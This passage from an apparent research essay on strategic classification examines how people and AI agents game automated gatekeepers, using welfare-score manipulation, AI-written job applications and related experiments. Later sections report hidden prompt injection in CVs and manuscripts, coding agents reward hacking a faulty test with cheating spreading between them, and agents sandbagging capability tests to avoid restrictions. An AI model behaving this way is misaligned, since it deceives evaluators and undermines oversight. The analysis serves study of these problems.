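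A programmed opponent also never adapts when it fails. In the experiments, an opponent that can't make a cat look like a vehicle gives up. A real one might settle for a second-best label, make a larger change, or attack a different system. If it would settle for "dog" when it can't get "truck", the matrix should have had a 1 for both from the start, and the strategic network's weakness against full adversaries matters.

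Ehrenberg and colleagues explore inferring an opponent's incentives from its attacks, which might let the gatekeeper learn the matrix. But attacks can reveal incentives only through the errors that the current classifier allows. An opponent who wants the classifier to output "truck" but can't make it do so may leave no trace, and one who wants any error will mostly cause "dog" errors, because those are easiest. The gatekeeper might conclude that this second opponent cares only about "dog" and train a network that is vulnerable to "truck" attacks. To distinguish an opponent who wants only "dog" from one who wants any error, the gatekeeper would need to see what opponents do after it blocks the easy errors.

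## How people respond to automated gatekeepers

Two assumptions of the gaming model need checking against evidence about real people. The first is that everyone wants output 1. The second is that people know the rule and make the easiest change that gets them accepted.

### Who gains from each error

A wrongful acceptance benefits the person accepted. Spammers want their messages delivered, fraudsters want their payments approved, and unsound borrowers want loans. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about a man who spent several months studying a digital lender's approvals, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Most people would call this an attack, but he only wanted his own applications approved and had no reason to get anyone else's refused.

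The distinction doesn't matter for stopping this man, because the gaming loss and the attack loss are equal on true negatives. It does matter for the lender's honest customers, because a lender that prepares for attack also gives up accuracy to protect them from someone who wants them refused. The lender should first ask whether such a person exists.

Applicants almost never want a correct acceptance overturned, so an attempt to overturn one usually has to come from someone else who gains from the refusal and can change the gatekeeper's input. Few people can do this to a borrower. A shop on an online marketplace is more exposed, because a competitor can file false reports against it and pick up its customers once the platform removes it.

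Even this competitor doesn't fully match the attack model, in which the opponent also helps dishonest shops to stay. A competitor wants its rivals refused whether or not they are honest, which is gaming with the two outputs swapped. One person would want honest shops refused and dishonest ones accepted only if they gained from the gatekeeper being wrong, for example by discrediting it. Otherwise, the platform faces a full attack only when different motives combine, as when dishonest shops improve their own records while competitors damage those of honest shops.

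### People who would rather be refused

Output 1 is sometimes a burden. In Sundaram and colleagues' example, workers without paid leave preferred to avoid a COVID-19 test that others wanted. If a classifier selects people for testing by their reported symptoms, these workers have a reason to hide a cough, and the others have a reason to exaggerate one.

Neither model fits this population. In the attack model, a person's preference depends on their true label, but here it depends on their job, and both groups include infected and uninfected people. A clinic that assumes gaming will require more severe symptoms to offset exaggeration, and will therefore miss even more of the infected workers who hide their symptoms.

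The difficulty arises because some people prefer output 1 and others prefer output 0. If everyone preferred output 0, as nearly everyone does when a tax office selects people for audit, swapping the outputs would turn the problem back into ordinary gaming.

### Officials who know the formula

The strongest evidence of precise gaming comes from a Colombian welfare system in which low scores qualified families for benefits. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed households and gave each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people.

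Municipal officials learned the formula some time after July 1997. In 1998 a sharp drop appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the cutoff of 47, with too many families just below it and too few just above. The drop grew until 2003. Scores from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, were smoothly distributed.

Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. Of the roughly 415,000 people in such families, 97% were below the cutoff, compared with about half of the respondents in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same survey supervisor. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of Björkegren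 and colleagues' paper, cites an estimate that the manipulation in Colombia was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

Officials did much of this, not the families themselves. Many families at first thought that an interview alone made them eligible. Local politicians wanted votes, and the drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer. A politician can gain a vote by making any family eligible, poor or not, so the preference has a single direction even though the manipulator is not the person being classified.

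The score of 31 doesn't fit the usual assumption that people game a score only as far as the cutoff. But faking an interview takes about the same effort whatever score it produces, and an official who has one set of answers that works can reuse it for thousands of families. The gaming loss is the same for a score of 31 as for 47.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) describes a similar case in New York. Teachers who graded high school exit exams raised some students' scores to just above the cutoff, which produced a jump in the distribution. Reforms in 2012 largely prevented this, and the jump disappeared. Students still had reasons to pass, but they couldn't set their scores as precisely as their teachers had.

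### What exact best response predicts

Suppose a lender accepts scores of 650 or more and everyone can add up to 30 points. If people respond precisely, everyone scoring from 620 to 649 moves to exactly 650, which leaves a spike there and no one from 620 to 649. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that such precision is unusual and that models of gaming should not assume it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that exact best response always produces a discontinuity if it changes the distribution at all. Letting costs differ between people changes who moves but not where they stop. If people choose a move that is only approximately best, they may go too far, but they never stop short, so there is still an empty stretch below the cutoff. (People who can't move at all would fill the empty stretch, but the spike would remain.)

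Two of the examples show no such pattern. The distribution of a set of FICO credit scores from 2003 looks continuous, although lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant just below a rounding point could gain a lot from a few fake reviews, but the distribution of ratings has no significant jump at those points.

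The credit scores are weak evidence because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders may use different cutoffs and other information, and a mixture of cutoffs would spread out any spike. The Yelp ratings are a better test because every restaurant faces the same rounding points, though the lack of a jump could also mean few restaurants cheat.

The assumption that everyone responds exactly matters when a lender regularly retrains its rule on its latest applicants. Suppose honest scores range from 0 to 10, people with honest scores of 5 or more repay, and everyone can move their score by up to 1 point. Suppose also that the lender eventually learns who would have repaid, including among those it refused. Under that assumption, a threshold of 6 is stable because it causes no errors for retraining to correct.

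Now suppose that 10% of people never change their features. A threshold of 6 excludes the ones who score between 5 and 6, all of whom would repay, so retraining lowers the threshold to 5. Unsound borrowers who score between 4 and 5 then move to exactly 5, and retraining raises the threshold to just above them. They move up to meet it, retraining raises it again, and the threshold creeps upward. At about 5.47, so many of the people gathered at the threshold are sound borrowers that dropping back to 5 causes fewer errors than excluding them all, and the cycle starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that rules like this have no stable threshold if a random share of people, however small, never respond while the rest respond exactly.

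The assumption also makes the lender too strict. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, exact best response leads to the highest optimal threshold, and therefore the highest social burden, of all models that share two properties: people never spend more than acceptance is worth, and anyone accepted at one threshold would also be accepted at a lower one. In the example, a lender that expects everyone to game will choose a threshold of 6. If 60% of people never game, that threshold wrongly refuses 6% of the population, while a threshold of 5 would wrongly accept only 4%.

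The proposed alternative, noisy response, assumes that each person responds to a threshold that differs from the real one by a random amount. If the real threshold is 650, someone who thinks it is 640 stops there and is refused, while someone who thinks it is 660 does more than necessary. The noise smooths out the spike at the threshold, so stable thresholds exist again, and the optimal threshold is lower than under exact response. The lender can estimate the amount of noise from individual data before it publishes any rule. The model still assumes that everyone wants to be accepted and changes only how precisely they respond.

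### People who change their own behaviour

People also respond imprecisely in experiments where they change their own behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi an app that recorded how they used their phones, as digital lending apps in Kenya do. In some weeks, the app paid them for a single behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text they sent. In later weeks, it offered them up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly chose who would see the formula it used to guess.

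The formula for high earners rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts but deducted money for outgoing texts. On average, people who saw it made about 14 more calls and sent about 18 fewer texts than in weeks without a challenge, while people who didn't see it made fewer calls and sent more texts. These estimates are too imprecise to rely on individually. Across all the formulas tested, 75.4% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 38.5% when they didn't.

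Even people who saw the formula needed help with it. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) reports that people in focus groups had difficulty with decimals. The researchers therefore stated the formulas in round numbers, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, and added a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could do so about twice as easily as someone at the 10th. When Björkegren and colleagues left the unexplained part of these differences out of their model, it predicted the errors of the published formulas no better than assuming that nobody would respond. The average response alone may therefore be of little use for predicting how well a gatekeeper's rule will work.

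Preparing for gaming still helped. Compared with keeping the ordinary formula secret, publishing it raised the prediction error by 23%, while publishing a formula designed to anticipate manipulation raised it by only 9.3%. But the experiment can't show whether people stop at a cutoff, because pay rose gradually with the predicted value, between a minimum and a maximum. It also can't show which outcome people prefer, because everyone was paid for the same one.

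A smaller study made the rule much easier to understand. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 online participants to divide 10 hours of preparation between the parts of a college application. A bar chart showed the true weight of each part. A part's score rose by 5 points an hour for the first four hours, 2.5 for the next four and 1 after that.

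| Parts of the application | Participants with an optimal answer |
|---|---|
| Two, with similar weights | 21 of 27 |
| Four, with similar weights | 14 of 25 |
| Two, with unequal weights | 5 of 24 |
| Four, with unequal weights | 1 of 24 |

In the hardest version, participants spent an average of about four hours too few on the most important part, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the least important part, which should have received none. The study paid people for their time, so some may not have tried very hard. It also had no cutoff, and nobody could lower a score.

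Ebrahimi and colleagues also analyse what happens when people misjudge the weights of a rule with a cutoff. Suppose a lender gives income a weight of 0.8 and savings a weight of 0.2, and accepts totals of 60 or more, but applicants think the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. One applicant scores 65 for income and 20 for savings, and another scores 35 and 65, so both think their total is 47. If each makes the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance, that they think will bring them to 60, both add 15 to income and 10 to savings. Their real totals are then 70 and 55. The first applicant was only 4 points short and did far more than necessary, while the second is still refused.

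Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a lender can lose, rather than benefit, when applicants are bad at gaming. This happens if those who fall short because of their mistakes include more sound borrowers than unsound ones.

Many people know only that an AI will assess them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, investigated how this knowledge affects their behaviour. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) reports that the research comprised twelve studies with over 13,000 participants, and HR Dive reports that it included a survey of 1,421 job candidates who had taken a game-based assessment. PsyPost (2026) explains that people tend to think of machines as purely rational, so they emphasise their analytical side and hide their emotions. These candidates want to be accepted, but they are responding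 to an imagined rule, and the real one may reward something else.

Sometimes people can easily guess which way to change their answers without knowing the formula used to judge them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer.

| Who responded | Knew the rule? | Precise response? | Stopped at the cutoff? | Moved in the rewarded direction? |
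|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian officials | Yes, after 1997 | Yes | Often, but some went well past it | Yes |
| New York teachers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenyans who saw the formula | Yes, with help | No | No cutoff | Mostly |
| Kenyans who didn't see it | No | No | No cutoff | Less than half the time |
| Participants in the college task | Yes | 41 of 100 | No cutoff | The only direction possible |
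| People assessed by AI | No | No | Not known | Towards what they thought AI rewards |

### Direction and precision

It is reasonable to assume that people game only towards acceptance when acceptance is a benefit and only applicants, or people acting for them, can change their features. Most of the support for this assumption comes from reasoning about who gains, since the experiments gave people no reason to want a refusal. The Colombian records are the best direct evidence, because officials there could have changed scores in either direction and almost all the suspicious scores were on the side that granted benefits. The assumption fails where competitors can damage each other's records or where some people prefer to be refused, and a gatekeeper can often recognise these cases in advance.

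The assumption about precision is much weaker. It fits insiders who know the formula and can edit the records, but not most people who have to change their own behaviour, unless software does the work for them.

If people know roughly what the rule rewards but respond imprecisely, the gaming loss is too optimistic, because it counts a true positive as accepted whenever an accepted point is within reach, even if that person never finds it. The manipulation-penalising loss remains an upper bound on the error rate as long as nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody the rule already accepts moves to a point it refuses. A lender can therefore have a good reason to use Lechner and Urner's one-sided version of attack even if all its applicants are gaming.

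People who don't know the rule can violate the second condition. A candidate whom an employer would have accepted for their warmth may hide that warmth to impress a machine, and be refused. The saboteur caused the same kind of error for the sound borrower at 660, but here the candidate causes it themselves while trying to get the job. Of the three losses, only the attack loss is still an upper bound on the error rate.

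But that bound is probably far too high, because people who guess wrong aren't searching for the most harmful change. In the Kenyan experiment, people did less damage when they guessed how to game the ordinary formulas than when they knew how the formulas worked. The formulas' typical error was $3.78 when people couldn't see them and $4.64 when they could.

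## How AI agents and AI-assisted applicants respond

Most people respond imprecisely to a gatekeeper when they have to change their own behaviour, but software can now do much of the work for them. An AI writing tool makes it easier to apply well, but the applicant values the job just as much as before. The reachable set N[x] therefore grows while the preference r stays the same, so the aim remains one-sided. AI agents that act for themselves are a harder case, because their preferences come from training and instructions, and a gatekeeper can't infer those preferences as easily as it can infer that a borrower wants a loan.

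### Cover letters after writing became cheap

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before such models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the models came into wide use, tailoring improved a worker's chances far less and no longer predicted completion.

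The older pattern fits Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which a signal is informative because good workers can send it with less effort than bad ones. In terms of reachable sets, a well-tailored letter was within reach of good workers but took more effort than bad workers would make. Once it takes almost no effort for anyone, all applicants can present the same letters, and a rule that relies on the letter can't tell them apart. This makes the learning problem simpler, since fewer patterns of outcomes are possible, but the employer loses a useful feature that more data will not bring back.

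To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to the earlier data and removed the proposals from it. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Other visible characteristics were a poor substitute for proposals because they explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. These figures assume that the signal is lost completely and nothing else changes, so they don't measure what has happened since.

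*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) comes closer to such a measurement. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click, and employers could not see who used it. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most from access. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks then fell by 52%, and the correlation with job offers became negative.

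Only 16.8% of letters came from the tool, but tailoring lost value in the others too. Some workers who wrote their own letters carefully therefore lost an advantage, although nobody was trying to harm them. Employers turned to work histories instead, and the correlation between callbacks and reputation scores rose by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers. An automated gatekeeper retrained on the new data would probably make the same change. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the release, so the wider losses in Galdin and Silbert's simulation had not appeared by then.

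### Unequal tools

Employers also use language models to read applications, and these models tend to favour their own style. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI spread and had several models produce their own versions. With content quality held constant, the major models' bias towards their own versions over the human ones ranged from 67% to 82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs.

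These candidates may have only wanted a better-written CV, and they gained from the screener's bias, perhaps without knowing about it. The employer can reduce this bias by telling the model to ignore where a CV came from or by adding votes from smaller models. These methods cut the bias by between 17% and 63%.

Under gaming, unequal access to AI matters more than a longer reach for everyone. Suppose again that honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that people with 5 or more are the true positives. If AI raises everyone's reach from 1 point to 2, the gatekeeper can keep its gaming loss at zero by raising its threshold from 6 to 7. If only half of the people at every score get the longer reach, no threshold has a gaming loss below 5%. A threshold of 6 lets in the true negatives between 4 and 5 who have AI, and a threshold of 7 shuts out the true positives between 5 and 6 who don't.

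Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) adapted strategic classification to this problem in *Two Tickets Are Better than One*. In their scheme, the employer runs each CV it receives through a language model and considers both versions. This resembles the revelation principle, since the employer makes the applicant's move for them. The paper also proves that as the employer generates more versions of each CV, its decision converges to one that does not depend on which group had better access to language models.

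### Hidden text and rewritten abstracts

Some applicants go further and use prompt injection, a technique from attack research. In a prompt injection, somebody places text in a document so that a language model reading it will do something other than its intended task. Security researchers usually allow for many possible goals, but job applicants and authors have used it for one, to seek a favorable evaluation.

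Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs for text that a machine would read but a person would not see. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text only added skills, experience or keywords and gave the screener no instructions. Applicants were already hiding text in 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models. In the dataset with the longer history, the share of CVs flagged was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

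Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but their own checks make the figure less certain. They estimated that about 14% of the flagged CVs were innocent. They also inspected only 100 of the CVs that both of their detectors had passed. They found nothing, but a sample that small can't rule out that the detectors missed another 1%. Their comparison with existing tools is more informative. Two general detectors, which look for injected instructions, found only 5% and 7% of confirmed cases. Those detectors' designers had prepared for the methods in the attack literature, while most applicants were padding their qualifications.

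In academic publishing, the hidden text more often consists of instructions. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 manuscripts that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The paper rejects the defence that these were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently served the manuscript authors' interests. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, treats the practice as research misconduct in its 2026 policy, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

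Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, had language models rewrite only the abstracts of papers, about 3.5% of the text. They define N(x) as the set of fluent versions of a manuscript that expert reviewers would judge about equally good, and the author picks the version with the highest AI rating. This is gaming in the strict sense, since the true label is fixed and the author wants a single outcome, though they call it an attack. They used rejected papers for their main results because those authors have the most to gain.

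For about 38% of the papers, the best of three rewrites raised the AI's rating by a statistically significant amount. Chance alone would produce this result for at most about 15% of papers, even if each rewrite were tested separately at the 5% level. Where the rewriting worked, the average rating rose by 1.31 points out of 10 with one reviewing model and by 0.88 with another. The average gain over all papers must be smaller, because these figures leave out the failures. Rewriting a paper took about five minutes and cost about $1. Rewrites made for one model often worked on others, so the author doesn't need to know which model will do the reviewing.

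An applicant's gain from manipulating an AI screener can disappear when everyone else does it too. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten synthetic CVs, some with an added line of empty self-praise or an instruction to the screener. When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one CV had such a line, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved it up by about four places. The gain shrank as more CVs included one, and almost vanished once about 80% did. When half of the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five, an instruction moved a less experienced candidate up by 6.5 places on average, past most of the more experienced ones.

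The basic theories of gaming and attack leave out this competition because they treat each applicant separately. In a ranking, one applicant's rise pushes another down, so a strong candidate can miss the shortlist even though everyone was only trying to get on it.

### More moves, but not many more examples

The required sample size grows much more slowly than an author's reach. In Li and colleagues' usual setting, an author with a language model can produce about 20 versions of an abstract in five minutes. If an author has ten hours and needs an hour to write each version by hand, the number of alternatives k is 10 by hand and 2,400 with the model. For a class of VC dimension 1, by the counting argument behind the log k bound, the induced class can shatter at most 6 such authors when k is 10 and at most 15 when k is 2,400. The limit on the dimension therefore rises by a factor of 2.5 when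 the number of alternatives rises by a factor of 240.

That reassurance depends on the gatekeeper having unmanipulated training data. In the hard case for online learning from manipulated features, a deterministic learner's unavoidable mistakes rise from 9 to 2,399. This case may become more common, because when an AI tool writes the first draft, there may be no original for the gatekeeper to see.

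### AI advice compared with the best response

Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested whether language models' advice comes close to the best response assumed in strategic classification. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each person should divide their effort between features such as education, income and debt. The prompts stated the aim but not the gatekeeper's rule. The table shows the average rise in the gatekeeper's score, which runs from 0 to 1.

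| Setting | Theoretical response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

A model can achieve a larger gain than the theoretical response because the theoretical response weighs gain against effort, and Xie and colleagues note that the models sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth. They conclude that the theory is a reasonable proxy for people who follow AI advice. The table supports this conclusion for most settings, but not for loans, where the advice achieved at most about a tenth of the theoretical gain.

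The loan rule rewarded having more property loans, and the theoretical response put most of its effort there. GPT-5 put almost none there. It told people to reduce their debts and raise their income, which is generally sensible advice but not what this rule rewarded. The models also tended to spread effort more evenly than the theory does. In the hiring setting, the theoretical response put nearly all its effort into computer skills, while GPT-4o split most of its effort between computer skills and education. Human participants in Ebrahimi and colleagues' college task made a similar mistake even though they could see the weights.

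The rewritten abstracts were more effective because the software could test each version on a reviewing model and keep the best. AI therefore makes gaming precise when it can query the gatekeeper or something similar, and otherwise gives the applicant a well-informed guess. Xie and colleagues' simulated people also followed the advice exactly, which real people may not do. Some of the recommended changes were real improvements that would alter the true label.

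### Agents that face a grader

Software written by AI agents often has to pass an automated check before it is accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on what agents do when such a check is wrong. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report a task that they could not complete as specified. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them running on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

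Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Of 68 single agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read it. Telling agents plainly what the gatekeeper rewards was therefore enough to make gaming much more common.

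Examples from other agents had a larger effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These agents sought acceptance, as the gaming model predicts, but they also behaved in ways it doesn't predict. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. An agent that weighed only what it stood to gain or lose would have little reason to copy a move that had just failed. Vaid suggests that agents also pick up a method from the record, much as they pick up other examples in their context.

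The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the theory's terms, it behaved as if r were zero, since it could have gained acceptance and did not try. The ranking of models may depend on the task, however. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments the researcher planted the first cheat.

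Contagion also violates the learning guarantees' assumption that each agent's response depends only on its own features and the published rule. A gatekeeper that tested agents one at a time would have measured a gaming rate of 7%, and would have badly underestimated gaming in a team where one cheat had already succeeded.

The faulty test also shows a weakness of the gaming loss. An agent that can write correct code has true label 1, but the test rejects its honest work. If the agent cheats and is accepted, the gaming loss is zero because an agent with true label 1 was accepted, even though the accepted code is worse than the rejected code. Lechner and Urner's manipulation-penalising loss counts an error here because the test rejects the honest submission, so it would alert the gatekeeper to the faulty test.

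### When a low score is the better result

If a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities leads to restrictions, an agent that prefers to avoid them gains by scoring low, which reverses the usual incentive. Let output 1 mean that the gatekeeper clears the agent and output 0 mean that it restricts the agent. An agent without the capability is a true positive and has no reason to change anything, because it gets clearance honestly. An agent with the capability is a true negative but may want clearance too. Only true negatives game the test, as in spam filtering, so the problem is still one-sided and the penalising loss equals the error rate.

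The gatekeeper's problem may still have no good solution. An agent can usually perform below its best, but it can't display an ability it lacks. If capable agents can reproduce every performance of a weak one, any rule based on performance alone must either clear the capable agents or restrict the weak ones. The gatekeeper then needs evidence that is harder to fake than a score. This argument is about incentives, and whether a given agent prefers one result to another is a separate question. If the gatekeeper can't tell which result the agent prefers, it has to allow for the agent shifting its score in either direction.

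### Worst-case models or incentive models for AI agents

Unknown goals are the best reason to prepare for attack, because a low attack loss guarantees a low error rate whatever those goals are. Vaid found that agents with the same instructions behaved very differently depending on the model, and that adding a single sentence changed how many cheated. The gatekeeper's estimate of an agent's preference in one setting may therefore be wrong in the next.

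Another argument for worst-case models is that AI can try many inputs. Suppose one in 1,000 rewrites of a weak paper would wrongly get it accepted. An author who tries 10 rewrites finds such a version about 1% of the time, and one who tries 2,400 finds it about 91% of the time. With that much search, it is reasonable to assume that an agent will find any accepted point within reach, though this would be too pessimistic for most people acting alone. But the argument concerns true negatives, for whom the gaming loss and the attack loss are equal. It supports assuming that agents respond precisely, but it does not cover agents who want a wrongful refusal.

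The argument from rare disasters has the same limit. If one wrongful acceptance could do enormous harm, the gatekeeper should give wrongful acceptances more weight, and it can do so under either model. The attack loss is still an average over agents, so it does not add this weight by itself, and it can be very low even if the one agent that could do the harm is accepted.

As with human applicants, the choice between one-sided gaming and worst-case attack depends on whether anyone wants true positives refused and is able to cause it. AI agents may make this easier, because an agent that reads web pages and documents might encounter text from a stranger that spoils the work it submits. The hidden text in CVs and manuscripts was meant to promote the people who submitted them, so for now this is a risk to assess case by case.

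Preparing for that risk everywhere would increase the loss, and more so as reach grows. In the example with scores from 0 to 10, the lowest attack loss is 20% when the reach is 1 point, 40% when it is 2 and 50% when it is 2.5, which is no better than tossing a coin. If everyone has the same reach, the lowest gaming loss is zero in all three cases. A gatekeeper that responds to better AI tools by assuming a full adversary may choose a rule that is useless against its actual applicants.

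A gatekeeper can instead assume the worst about how far applicants can change their inputs, while still assuming that they all want to be accepted, as in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's method. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) adds that the gatekeeper's own choices affect the costs of manipulation, which lax oversight or a platform's design can lower. For example, an employer that replaces a human reader with a language model gives applicants a reason to try hidden text.

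For graders of AI work, the penalising loss is a better default than either extreme because it gives the grader no credit when good work can pass only through cheating. A gatekeeper with reason to expect manipulation aimed at getting acceptable work refused should accept the drawbacks of the attack loss in return for its protection.
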